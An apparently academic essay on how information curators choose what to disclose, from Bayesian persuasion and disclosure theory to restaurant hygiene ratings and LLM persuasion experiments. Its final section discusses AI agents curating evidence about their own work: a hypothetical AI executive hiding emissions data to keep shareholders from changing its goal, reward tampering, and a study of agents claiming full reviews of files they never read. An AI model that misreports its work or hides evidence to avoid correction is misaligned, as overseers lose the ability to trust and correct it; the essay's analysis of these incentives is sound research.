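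Kamenica and Gentzkow's other main example is harder to reconcile with the claim that the incentive grows as goals move apart. A lobbyist can commission a study for a politician, who wants to set a policy equal to some unknown number ω between 0 and 1. The lobbyist's ideal policy is αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is an extreme policy that his industry favours and α, also between 0 and 1, is the weight he puts on the facts. He commissions a study that fully reveals ω if α is above one half, and no study if α is below one half.

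How extreme ω* is doesn't affect whether the lobbyist wants the politician to be informed. The politician sets the policy at her best estimate of ω, and no study can raise that estimate on average. A study only makes the policy follow the facts more closely, and whether the lobbyist likes that depends on α alone. Crawford and Sobel's adviser would likewise reveal everything if she could commit, however large her bias b was. A wide gap between goals therefore gives an agent a reason to curate only if less information would bring the receiver's actions closer to what the agent wants.

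### What commitment adds

The prosecutor gets his 60 convictions because he commits to an investigation before he knows the facts. Kamenica and Lin (2024) study the case without this commitment in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*. If the prosecutor sees the facts first and can then say anything, he will say "guilty" every time, so the judge ignores him and acquits everyone. Committing therefore gains him 60 convictions per 100 defendants.

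Half of that value depends on treating innocent defendants differently at random. If the prosecutor can commit but has to treat them all alike, his best choice is full disclosure, which yields 30 convictions. Kamenica and Lin prove a general version for settings with finitely many facts and actions. Leaving aside rare coincidences in preferences, commitment helps a curator only if the best policy he could commit to treats identical cases differently. For example, if a school gains by binding itself to a grading policy, its best policy will give different grades to some students who are the same in every way that matters to employers or to the school.

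Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their result holds even if the prosecutor can conceal findings, provided that the judge knows which investigation he ran and can verify whatever he tells her. American law comes fairly close to what the model assumes. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and they already have reason to disclose evidence of guilt. But the rule covers only evidence that exists and doesn't require a prosecutor to order a test that might clear someone, so he could obey it fully and still get his 60 convictions.

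Few curators outside a courtroom can make such a promise believable, because the receiver would have to know about every investigation they ran. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2025) point out in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* that a drug company can register one trial and then run others that nobody hears about.

People do behave differently when they can commit. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested this with 384 subjects from New York University. A computer drew one ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. Each sender first announced a rule for what to report about each colour. In one version, the message came from this rule 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, it came from a rule the sender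 could secretly revise after seeing the ball.

The researchers measured how informative each rule was by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make. When senders could say anything, the announced rules scored 0.43 but the revised ones scored only 0.02, because senders reneged almost completely once they knew the colour.

When senders were limited to hard evidence, the effect reversed, with the announced rules scoring 0.83 and the revised ones 0.99. Commitment therefore makes cheap talk more informative and hard evidence less so. Without commitment, a sender with hard evidence has to worry about what her silence will suggest. If she commits to staying silent in some of the good cases, she can make silence look harmless. But Fréchette and colleagues found a group of senders who acted as if their announced rules didn't bind them.

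### Do more capable persuaders gain more?

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor finds the best investigation without effort. Real curators have to work out what to reveal, so more capable ones might gain more. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, tested this with seven language models as senders. Each tried to persuade a receiver of a claim taken from one of four collections of arguments and online debates. The receiver was always Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, which rated the claim on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The table shows how far its rating moved on average across 475 cases.

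| Sender | Gain after one round | Gain after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |

The three strongest models gained the most, and their lead grew when they could respond to the receiver over several rounds. Size alone made little difference, since Llama-3.3-70B barely beat a model from the same family with about a ninth as many parameters. Training also helped. Cheng and You rewarded an even smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, for successful persuasion in about 2,700 practice cases. Its three-round gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38, and from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 against Mistral-7B, a receiver it had never practised on.

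Those last figures suggest that the receiver matters at least as much as the sender. Before any training, the 3-billion-parameter model moved Mistral-7B further than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B.

This is some evidence that more capable senders gain more from persuasion, but weaker evidence about curating. The senders didn't commit to any rule about what they would reveal, and nobody compared their results with those of full disclosure. Stronger models may simply write better arguments. When Cheng and You had a language model classify the messages, appeals to evidence were among the three most common strategies for weak and strong senders alike. The receivers were also models, although 45 human annotators who checked 149 conversations mostly found the receivers' changes of view reasonable.

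### Adding a defence lawyer

Suppose the prosecutor runs his best investigation, which incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent people, and the defence can now commission a test too. It chooses one that proves the guilt of one of these defendants and reveals nothing about anyone else. The judge convicts that defendant. Of the other 59, 29 are guilty, which is 49%, so the judge acquits them all.

The prosecutor would have done better to reveal everything, which guarantees him 30 convictions whatever the defence does. The defence can also limit him to 30 by revealing everything. One side's gain is the other's loss, so every equilibrium has exactly 30 convictions. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, show that whenever the judge is left in doubt, at least one side can gain by changing its investigation, as the defence did here. With two possible facts, such as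 guilt and innocence, the truth comes out in every equilibrium unless neither side cares about the verdict.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied a related problem, in which the parties already hold evidence that the decision-maker can verify. In their work on competition, Gentzkow and Kamenica give the condition for full disclosure in that setting, which is that at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is. In a trial, that party is the defence if the accused is innocent and the prosecutor if he is guilty. Neither has to care about the truth for its own sake. But if both lawyers want to keep a fact out of court, their rivalry gives neither a reason to mention it.

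Milgrom and Roberts find that a sophisticated judge who knows what each party wants may not need competition between them. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is generally not enough, though it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

Each side must also be able to produce evidence. Ravindran and Cui find that when the parties have a very limited choice of investigations, competition can reduce the receiver's information. The requirement isn't very demanding, because a version of their result still holds if each party has only one basic kind of test but can repeat it as often as it likes. A defence lawyer with no money for tests can't run even the basic one, so the judge again convicts 60 people. This fits the second claim, about power, since the prosecutor's gain depends on his own control over the evidence and on how little of it anyone else can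 produce.

### When both sides get equal coverage

The trial also depends on a rule against false evidence. Shapiro (2016), in *Special Interests and the Media*, drops that rule and puts a journalist between the rival interests and the public, with climate change as the main application. In the model, a voter starts out undecided between two views and chooses a policy between 0 and 1. The facts either clearly support one view or are mixed. Two interest groups want opposite policies. If the facts go against one group, that group can pay to produce a claim that the voter can't tell from a fact, for instance by finding a credentialed scientist to make it.

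The journalist knows the facts but is worried about her reputation. Some journalists are controlled by one side and always write one-sided stories. Reporting both sides is therefore a safe way for an independent journalist to show that she isn't one of them. If an interest group gives her a claim that contradicts the facts, she reports both the claim and the facts.

A one-sided report would give the group its worst policy, while a balanced one leaves the voter undecided, so she chooses the midpoint. If the group's whole stake in the policy is v, a balanced report is worth v/2 to it. An industry with $100 million at stake, for example, would pay up to $50 million to keep her undecided. When nearly all journalists are independent but worried about their reputations, the voter learns nothing if a claim costs less than v/2 and all the facts if it costs more.

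In the intermediate cases, where groups only sometimes pay for claims, Shapiro finds that the voter is no better off when better science makes the facts clear more often, because the groups respond by making more false claims.

Both parts of this mechanism have real examples. In a leaked 1998 memo, a public relations representative of the American Petroleum Institute proposed recruiting five independent scientists, training them for media work, and measuring success partly by the share of articles that raised questions about climate science. According to a study that Shapiro cites, 69% of US television news broadcasts on human-caused climate change from 1995 to 2004 gave the competing views roughly equal attention. In 2010, only 52% of Americans said that most scientists believed global warming was happening.

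Shapiro calls the evidence suggestive. Voters' existing ideology and the entertainment value of a controversy probably explain some of the same facts. A model in which the voter may never learn anything clearly goes too far, but the model is more useful for explaining what slows learning.

The model also implies that journalists might remedy the problem by disclosing their politics, which many newsrooms forbid. The *New York Times* handbook that Shapiro quotes, for example, bars staff from wearing campaign buttons and warns them about bumper stickers on the family car. If readers know that a journalist votes Republican, they are unlikely to think an environmental group has captured her when she reports that climate change is real. She can then report the facts plainly when they go against her own side, but she still has a reason to hedge when they favour it.

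Competition worked in the courtroom because the judge could trust each piece of evidence and see all of it. Some AI safety researchers hope to use the same kind of competition to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. In their proposal, called debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, which may be a person or another model. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors, as the two lawyers do. But if the judge can't tell a false claim from a true one even after the other side has challenged it, the judge is in the same position as Shapiro's voter. Cheng and You's results give some reason to worry about weak judges, since a single round with an untrained 3-billion-parameter model moved Mistral-7B by 1.2 points out of a possible six. However, that sender did not face an opponent, which debate is supposed to provide.

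A rival can also do damage without producing any evidence. In Jain (2023), *Informing agents amidst biased narratives*, a researcher who wants only what is best for a voter publishes data about an immigration policy, and a politician who always wants the policy then offers his own explanation of the data. The voter believes whichever explanation makes the data more likely, given her prior beliefs. If the data show low unemployment among immigrants, the researcher concludes that immigrants help the economy, while the politician says that they are taking local people's jobs. A voter who was only mildly against the policy may find the politician's explanation more plausible. In that case full disclosure can leave her worse off than no data, and the researcher does best with a deliberately less precise study, whose results are harder to explain away.

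This is a problem for the fourth claim, that these incentives support open information norms. The researcher has the same goals as the voter but still has a reason to curate, because a third party's goals differ from theirs. Jain gives the real example of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which published only part of its data on the effects of vaccination to reduce the risk of misinterpretation. The argument depends on the voter judging explanations only by how well they fit the data. If she allowed for the politician's motives, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge allows for the prosecutor's, she could discount his story, and the researcher would have less reason to withhold data.

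## A seller who can stay silent about quality

Unlike the prosecutor in the last case, who had to report whatever his investigation found, a car dealer or restaurant owner can usually choose to show proof of quality or say nothing. In the standard economic model of a seller with hard evidence, she hides nothing because everyone knows how much she knows. This conflicts with the second claim, which implies that the more she knows that her customers don't, the more she gains by hiding it.

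### Why silence unravels

Suppose a seller knows the quality of her product, a number between 0 and 1, and can prove it at no cost. Buyers know only that every value is equally likely, and they pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If all sellers stayed silent, buyers would pay 0.50, so every seller with quality above 0.50 would do better to disclose it. Once those sellers disclose, the remaining silent sellers have an average quality of 0.25. Buyers now pay a silent seller 0.25, so sellers with quality between 0.25 and 0.50 disclose too. The price paid to silent sellers keeps halving in this way until only a seller with quality of exactly 0 has no reason to disclose.

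Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described this unravelling in 1981. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) separates two parts of the argument. The first is that full disclosure is an equilibrium, since no seller gains from silence if buyers assume that silent sellers have the lowest quality. The second, stronger part is that there is no other equilibrium, because in any group of silent sellers, some are better than the group's average and would gain by disclosing their quality.

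The seller wants the highest possible price whatever the quality, so she is as biased as the most biased adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model. Unlike that adviser, who could convey nothing, she reveals everything because she has hard evidence.

Unravelling depends on several assumptions:

- Buyers know that the seller has proof.
- Showing the proof costs nothing. If it costs c, a seller of quality t gets t − c by disclosing. If everyone below her is silent, she gets t/2 by joining them, so she is indifferent when t = 2c. A cost of 0.05 keeps the worst tenth of sellers silent.
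- A seller who looks slightly better always earns slightly more.
- Buyers notice silence and draw the right conclusion from it.

The third assumption fails in many ordinary purchases. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that a buyer often chooses only whether to buy. Say he buys at a fixed price if he expects the quality to be at least 0.6. Under full disclosure, 40% of sellers make a sale. But if every seller above 0.2 proves only that her quality is at least 0.2, the average quality in that group is 0.6, so the buyer buys from all of them and 80% of sellers make a sale. A seller with a quality of 0.9 has no reason to prove more, because she already has the sale. Full disclosure is still an equilibrium, but no longer the only one. In the equilibrium where 80% of sellers make a sale, they do as well as they could by committing to a filter in advance,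 as the prosecutor did.

The assumption also fails for a customer who faces a monopolist. If she proves how much the product is worth to her, he charges her that much and she gains nothing. Ali and colleagues show that in such settings almost any result a curator could reach by committing to a filter can also arise without commitment. They apply their model to health insurance. In 2008 the US Congress barred health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results, out of concern that if people could show good results, they would in effect have to show all their results. In the model, letting customers disclose can leave them better or worse off, depending on the equilibrium.

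### When the seller may have nothing to show

In 1985 Ronald Dye relaxed the first assumption. In a version of his model with the same range of qualities, a seller has proof with probability p and otherwise has nothing to show. Buyers know p, but they can't tell which kind of seller they are facing, and a seller without proof can't prove that she has none. Sellers with proof of a quality above some level t disclose it. Those with proof of a lower quality stay silent and blend in with the sellers who have nothing to show. The level t follows in four steps:

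1. A share 1 − p of all sellers have no proof. Their average quality is 1/2.
2. A share pt have proof and hide it. Their average quality is t/2.
3. The average quality of everyone who is silent, and so the price of silence, is [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt].
4. A seller with proof of quality t must be indifferent between disclosing it and staying silent, so this price equals t. Multiplying out gives

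(p/2)t² + (1 − p)t − (1 − p)/2 = 0

The solution between 0 and 1 is t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

| Chance that a seller has proof, p | Sellers with proof hide it below t | Share of all sellers who hide proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.49 | 5% |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 21% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |

The middle column goes against the second claim. As access to evidence becomes more common, a seller who has it can hide less of it, because buyers are less willing to believe that a silent seller has nothing to show. The last column is more mixed. Total hiding rises at first, because few sellers have anything to hide when proof is rare. It peaks when three sellers in four have proof, then falls to zero.

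Buyers don't lose money on average, since they pay silent sellers the average value of the products those sellers offer. The cost falls on sellers with no proof. Their products are worth 0.50 on average, but when p is 0.9, buyers pay them only 0.24.

All of this assumes that buyers know p. Suppose they think that half of sellers have proof when in fact all of them do. They still pay 0.41 for a product whose seller stays silent, so every seller whose product is worth less than that hides her proof. Those products are worth 0.21 on average, about half what buyers pay. The more buyers underestimate how many sellers have proof, the more a seller with a low-quality product gains by hiding hers.

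### Evidence that nobody else can count

A seller with thousands of test results or customer reviews can do more than show or hide a single proof. Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, observes that it is easier to check that submitted data are real than that they are complete. In her model, the sender's dataset is so large that chance plays no part in it. The sender can drop any observations, and the receiver doesn't know how many there were to start with.

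Suppose 80% of customers like a good product and 50% like a bad one. A seller with a bad product and 1,000 reviews has 500 favourable ones. If she deletes 375 of the unfavourable reviews, she is left with 625 reviews, of which 80% are favourable, just as a seller with a good product and 625 reviews would have. She can't make her product look like a good one with 1,000 reviews, because she would need 800 favourable ones.

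Gao calls this an imitation strategy and shows that it supports the equilibrium best for buyers. Sellers with bad products and a lot of data do better than they would under full information. Sellers with good products and little data do worse, because buyers remain sceptical even when these sellers show everything they have. If buyers know how many reviews each seller started with, they can see that some are missing, and unravelling returns. The more uncertain buyers are about that number, the more sellers imitate.

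So among sellers of bad products, those with the most data gain the most from curating. This result fits the second claim better than Dye's model does, but again only because buyers can't observe how much data the seller has.

The seller can also choose how much evidence to gather. In a model by Dai and colleagues, a sender runs one public experiment, then can secretly run more, up to a limit the receiver doesn't know, and publish only the results she likes. Their example can be read as a receiver deciding how many units to buy of a product that is either good or bad. He buys none if he thinks the chance that it is good is below one third, three if he thinks it is above two thirds, and two if it is in between.

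Suppose that after the public test, the buyer believes the product is good with probability one half and plans to order two units. The seller can now secretly run a test that shows whether the product is good, and publish the result only if it is. If the buyer doesn't suspect this, he orders three units when the product is good and still orders two when it is bad. If he does suspect it, he treats a missing second result as evidence that the product is bad. If more than half of sellers could run such a test, a missing result lowers his probability that the product is good below one third, and he orders nothing.

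When the buyer knows how many extra tests the seller can run, she can prove that she has hidden nothing by running that many uninformative tests and publishing them all. A seller who can't run any extra tests has no such proof to offer a buyer who thinks she might be able to. Dai and colleagues prove that with enough uncertainty about how many extra tests she can run, the seller always does worse than she would if she could promise not to run secret tests, provided that her best public test sometimes leaves the buyer at a belief, such as one half, where a further favourable result would help her. She may gain from secret tests once she can run them, but she would do better overall to give them up in advance if buyers would believe her promise.

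### True evidence that never adds up

*Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence* (Bird and Frug, 2025) works out when a buyer who can't see through the curator's filter today will eventually do so, if true evidence keeps arriving. In the paper's basic setting, the curator sees two independent results each period and must publish exactly one.

Suppose a good product passes 80% of tests and a bad one passes 20%. A seller with a good product has to publish a pass whenever both results in a period are passes, so she publishes one in at least 64% of periods. A seller with a bad product can publish a pass unless both results are failures, so she publishes one in at most 36% of periods. The rate is always higher for the good product, so a buyer who waits long enough learns the truth whatever the sellers do.

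Now suppose the tests are less accurate, with pass rates of 60% and 40%. The good seller's minimum is 36% and the bad seller's maximum is 64%. Both can publish a pass in exactly half of all periods, and then the record tells buyers nothing, however long it gets. The general condition for this, with θ as the pass rate in each state, is

θ²(good) ≤ 1 − (1 − θ(bad))²

When the tests are equally accurate for good and bad products, the dividing line is an accuracy of about 71%.

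Even a seller with a good product may go along with this, despite seeming to have no reason to. In one of Bird and Frug's equilibria, both kinds of seller publish a pass whenever they can until buyers are convinced enough to buy. Their reports then become uninformative, so buyers never learn anything that would make them stop buying. In the long run, a refined version of this strategy sells almost as much as a curator could by committing to a filter, unless buyers start out just short of being convinced.

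The curator doesn't need to know the truth at the start. Bird and Frug describe a bureaucrat who wants to prevent a costly reform, and a politician who will carry it out only if she is 95% sure which reform is right. At first neither knows. If signals are 60% accurate, the bureaucrat reveals one of his two signals at random in each of the first seven periods. By then he has seen twice as much as the politician, which is enough for him to block her learning forever.

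Unravelling fails in this case because the curator can publish only one result in each period, so even an honest curator can't show both. The receiver knows exactly how many results the curator has, so uncertainty about access isn't the cause. A rule that limits how much a curator may disclose, perhaps to keep reports short, can therefore help a curator hide results as effectively as uncertainty does.

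### What buyers make of silence

The models above assume that receivers think carefully about what silence means. If some don't, sellers have another reason to stay silent. Suppose every seller has proof, but a share n of buyers ignore silence and assume average quality, 0.50, while the rest draw the right conclusion. A seller of quality t who can't tell these buyers apart is indifferent between showing proof and staying silent when t = n/2 + (1 − n)t/2, which gives t = n/(1 + n). The worst fifth of sellers therefore stay silent if a quarter of buyers are naive, and the worst third if half are.

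Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in the laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In their game, a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted. The researchers also asked senders what they expected receivers to do, and asked receivers what they believed about the undisclosed information.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Receivers acted on their stated beliefs, but many were not sceptical enough about silence, so withholding was a sensible response. Receivers showed this lack of scepticism when they didn't get repeated feedback, which customers seldom get. For example, someone who eats at a restaurant that displays no hygiene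 rating and doesn't fall ill learns very little about how clean the kitchen is.

Restaurant hygiene is a convenient field test because inspectors rate every kitchen, but the rules about displaying ratings differ by country. Wales has required food businesses to display their 0-to-5 rating since 2013, and Northern Ireland has done so since 2016. Display is voluntary in England. In autumn 2025, the UK's Food Standards Agency sent mystery shoppers to 1,336 businesses. They found a rating sticker at 95% of the businesses in Wales, 92% in Northern Ireland and 70% in England.

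The law probably explains most of this difference, because the difference disappears online, where businesses may choose whether to display their rating. Of the businesses with their own website, only 8% in Wales, 2% in Northern Ireland and 9% in England displayed their rating there.

The agency also audited 413 English businesses with ratings of 0 to 2. Only 18% displayed a sticker, as the theory predicts. But low-rated businesses make up just 3% of the total in England. If about four in five of them display nothing, they account for about 8% of all businesses without a sticker on display. A missing sticker therefore makes a low rating more likely, but a customer who assumed the worst, as buyers do in the unravelling argument, would usually be wrong. Businesses that didn't display a rating most often said that they had nowhere suitable to put the sticker, or that they had never received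 one.

When low-rated businesses did display a sticker, it was a less reliable guide to their rating than the absence of one. Of the 71 stickers the auditors found, only one was valid. Most of the others seem to have come from an earlier inspection with a better result. A sticker is hard evidence of the rating on the day of the inspection, but an owner can keep it in the window after the rating drops.

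In Maricopa County, Arizona, even the cleanest restaurants often declined to post a grade. From October 2011, managers could choose at each routine inspection whether to receive a letter grade from A to D and have it posted online. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) reports the results of about 65,000 such inspections. Managers agreed to post the grade in only 58% of them, and 49% of those who declined would have received an A.

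Restaurants with an A disclosed more often than those with a B, and those with a B more often than the rest. But among the A restaurants, those with fewer violations disclosed less often. The researchers think this is countersignalling, in which the best sellers stay silent to set themselves apart from merely good ones who are eager to prove themselves. They compare it to economics professors who leave "Doctor" off their voicemail greetings. In support of this, A restaurants with better Yelp reviews and better past inspections were less likely to disclose, while B, C and D restaurants showed no such pattern.

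Maricopa's restaurants were hiding little, though, because the county's website still showed the details of every inspection. Anyone could work out a missing grade with one more click and some arithmetic. Managers also had to decide whether to disclose their grade before the inspection began, so they didn't know for sure what it would be. Some grades may be missing only because an employee couldn't find the manager in time.

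### Language models that can check, at a price

A buyer can also check some of a seller's claims, which falls between taking the seller's word and having full proof. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) built a game around such checks and had five language models play both sides in job applications, medical insurance claims and used-car listings. The sender knew 12 or 24 facts, half of which the receiver could check, and wrote a message about them. Each fact the sender stated reduced its payoff, and a lie exposed by a check brought a heavy penalty. The receiver could make at most four checks in the smaller game and eight in the larger one, and each check reduced its payoff. It then estimated all the facts. Each pair of models played 90 rounds in each size of game.

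| Model | Average payoff as sender | Average payoff as receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that models that are good in one role tend to be bad in the other. Kimi and Gemini fit that description, but GPT-5-mini did well in both roles and GPT-4.1-mini did badly in both, and five models are too few to settle the question. GPT-4.1-mini did badly as a receiver mostly because it spent more than twice as much on checks as the other models in both sizes of game, though its estimates were nearly as accurate as theirs.

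Senders responded differently to the threat of a check. GPT-4.1-mini stated no falsehoods but left out more than half of the facts, weighted by importance. Kimi made false claims about checkable facts, which worked in the smaller game but less well in the larger one, where receivers caught it more often. Gemini left out the most, and Mahmud and colleagues attribute its poor results as a sender to the suspicion this caused.

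That suspicion was fairly mild on average. In the smaller game, receivers estimated the facts a sender had left out at 0.03 to 0.10 below their expected value. In the larger game, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini made almost no such reduction. Jin and colleagues found that people similarly read too little into silence, but doing so may be more reasonable here. Each statement cost money, so a sender might have left out a fact to save money, as in the version of the seller's problem where showing proof has a cost.

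To isolate the effect of checking, the researchers then varied the rules for one pair, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. When statements were free and nobody could check them, Grok's false claims increased sharply. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about every fact Grok mentioned, the false claims nearly stopped, and Grok instead curated the evidence by leaving out facts that didn't help it. Even so, the receiver's estimates were most accurate under this last rule and least accurate when it could check nothing.

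Receivers can also improve. When Mahmud and colleagues told Grok how the most successful receivers had used their checks, its payoff in the larger game rose by 6.5%. Most of the gain came from checking less, and its accuracy did not fall.

### Can a receiver fully model the filter?

Most of the theory in this section relies on a receiver who can work out, at least in principle, what the curator would have shown in every case. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, has argued that a reasoner with limited computing power can't always do this, even when the speaker is perfectly honest. One way to put the argument is to imagine a listener who hears statements of logic and mathematics from someone who may know more than he does. Suppose that:

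- he is certain that everything the speaker asserts is true;
- he is certain that contradictions are false;
- he allows at least a small chance of hearing any statement that isn't a contradiction;
- he can calculate how likely he is to hear each statement.

By the first two conditions, the listener's chance of hearing a contradiction is exactly zero, and by the third, his chance of hearing any other statement is above zero. He could therefore tell whether any statement contains a hidden contradiction by calculating his chance of hearing it. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no general procedure can do this, so the listener must lack at least one of the four properties.

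One reply is to drop the first condition and treat the speaker as almost always right. The listener can then assign a small probability to hearing a contradiction that he hasn't spotted. This is probably how people think about experts, but it is a larger change than it seems, because the usual treatment of filtered evidence assumes that whatever you observe is true and that you are uncertain only about why you were shown it. Without that assumption, the listener also has to decide how much to believe each statement, as he would with cheap talk.

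Another reply is that people often learn from sources they can't model. Anyone can believe that a calculator's answers are correct without being able to predict them. That belief is easy to state, but a limited reasoner can't represent everything that follows from it, so the calculator is an example of Demski's problem as much as an answer to it. Still, it shows that people can use a source well without modeling it completely.

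A customer has little trouble interpreting a missing hygiene rating, since she can list the six possible stickers and the empty window and ask what each would mean. Silence is harder to interpret when the curator can reason further than the receiver, because the receiver can't list what the curator might have said instead. The receiver then can't tell what the curator has left out, even if everything the curator does say is true.

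## AI agents reporting on their own work

A person who gives an AI agent a long task usually sees little of what it does. The agent reads files, runs programs and writes a report, and the person uses that report to decide whether to accept the work, correct it or retrain the agent. The agent therefore curates evidence about itself. Retraining can change the agent's goal, which gives it a possible reason to curate that a car dealer doesn't have, because a dealer's customers can only refuse to buy.

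### A graphical test for the incentive

Researchers look for such reasons by drawing a causal influence diagram. One node stands for the agent's decision, another for its reward (the score that training pushes it to maximise), and the others for facts about the world, such as what the overseer believes. An arrow means one thing directly affects another.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved that a diagram with a single decision allows an incentive to control a variable exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to the reward. For an overseer's belief, the chain is

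agent's decision → overseer's belief → agent's reward

If the first link is missing, the agent can't affect the belief. If the second is missing, it gains nothing by doing so.

An agent's incentive to control its overseer's belief can be defined exactly. Let U be the agent's reward under an optimal policy. Let U(d) be its reward if everything else stayed the same but the overseer held the belief she would have held had the agent made a different decision d. The agent has this incentive if, under every optimal policy, the expected value of U(d) differs from that of U for some d.

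Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts change a user's opinions, and her opinions affect what she clicks, so the system may get more reward by making her more emotional and therefore easier to predict. They propose rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from her original preferences. The system can then earn reward by finding posts she would like, but not by changing her opinions.

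Designers can use this test before they have any numbers, because it needs only the arrows. For the same reason, it can't measure how strong an incentive is. A path means that an incentive is possible, but whether an agent gains by curating still depends on the values, chances and penalties in the sum from the first section.

### An AI chief executive with a goal to lose

Suppose an AI system runs a company whose shareholders have told it to maximise profit. The shareholders don't know how much the company's factories emit. If they did, they would probably tell the system to accept a lower profit in return for cleaner factories. The system is writing the company's annual report and can include the emissions data or leave them out.

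Next year the company will earn $100 million with the old factories or $70 million with cleaner ones. Shareholders who see the data change the goal 90% of the time. Those who don't see them change it 10% of the time, because they may hear about the emissions elsewhere. If the system judges next year's results by this year's goal, its expected score is

- with the data: 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 100 = $73 million
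- without the data: 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 100 = $97 million

Leaving out the data is worth $24 million to the system, before any penalty. The path runs

annual report → shareholders' belief → next year's goal → next year's factories → profit, as this year's goal counts it

To have a reason to curate the evidence, the system only has to foresee that a new goal would lead to choices that rate poorly under its present goal. It doesn't have to like deception or want to survive. It starts with the goal the shareholders gave it, but the two goals diverge because the shareholders' goal depends on the evidence and the system's doesn't.

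### Removing the path, and the price

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses a similar problem in a small grid world. The agent is mistakenly rewarded for collecting rocks at first, and a user will change the reward to one for collecting diamonds if the agent passes by. An agent that foresees the change and judges it by its current reward does best by avoiding the user and collecting rocks. An agent that plans as though its current reward will always guide its actions has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds.

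The same change would remove the path in the company example, because the system would no longer count a new goal's effect on next year's factories. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes another approach, which scores an action only by the effects that don't pass through a "delicate" part of the world. A part of the world is delicate if designers can't easily write a reward for it and deliberate influence can easily harm it. People's political beliefs are an example.

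| Training arrangement | What it costs |
|---|---|
| The system plans as though its goal will never change | It can't prepare for a new goal, and may later have to undo its own work |
| The system serves the goal shareholders would have chosen after a fixed, standard report | Someone must choose a safe report and predict how people would respond to it, and the system may ignore a real correction |
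| The system's score treats shareholders' beliefs as if a default action had produced them | Designers need a causal model they trust, and the system may still change beliefs by accident |
| Shareholders' feedback trains only a new system, never the one that wrote the report | Feedback arrives only after a whole task |

Each arrangement works only under certain conditions. The first fails if shareholders who see the data can also close a factory themselves, because what they believe can then affect profit even if the goal stays the same. The last fails if the old system's score depends on what its successor does.

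The difficulty with the third is measurement. An action's early effects often influence both beliefs and results, and no experiment can separate the two influences. Farquhar and colleagues therefore note that, beyond a single step, experiments can't identify the quantity the agent should maximise.

Another design has the agent treat people's instructions as evidence of what they really want and try to provide it. This works only if their wishes are fixed, because then the agent's only reason to influence the instructions is to make them more informative. But the shareholders' wishes change with what they read, so an agent rewarded for satisfying whatever they end up wanting gains by steering them towards wishes that are easy to satisfy.

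Removing the path by which an agent gains from the reader's beliefs doesn't guarantee accurate reports. Farquhar and colleagues assume that beliefs are "stable", meaning that an agent with no motive to distort them is unlikely to do harm. But an agent without a motive can still mislead, either through carelessness or by imitating how such reports usually read. Strategic curation, unlike these two, should change with what the agent gains from the reader's belief. Training complicates this distinction because it reinforces whatever reports scored highly, which can produce a habit that serves the agent's reward without any planning.

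### Reviews of files the agent never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., September 2026) compared agents' reports with logs of what the agents had done. The study gave twelve models five review tasks, such as checking a billing service for security flaws or a set of mathematical proofs for errors. All the files fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The prompts asked the agents to state how they had scoped the review and didn't encourage them to hide anything.

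A file counted as read if a single line unique to it appeared in the output of the agent's tools. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of the reports from those runs, 80.4% misled the user, either by claiming a full review or by not mentioning the unread files.

| Model | Runs with unread files | Of these, claimed a full review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted it |
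|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
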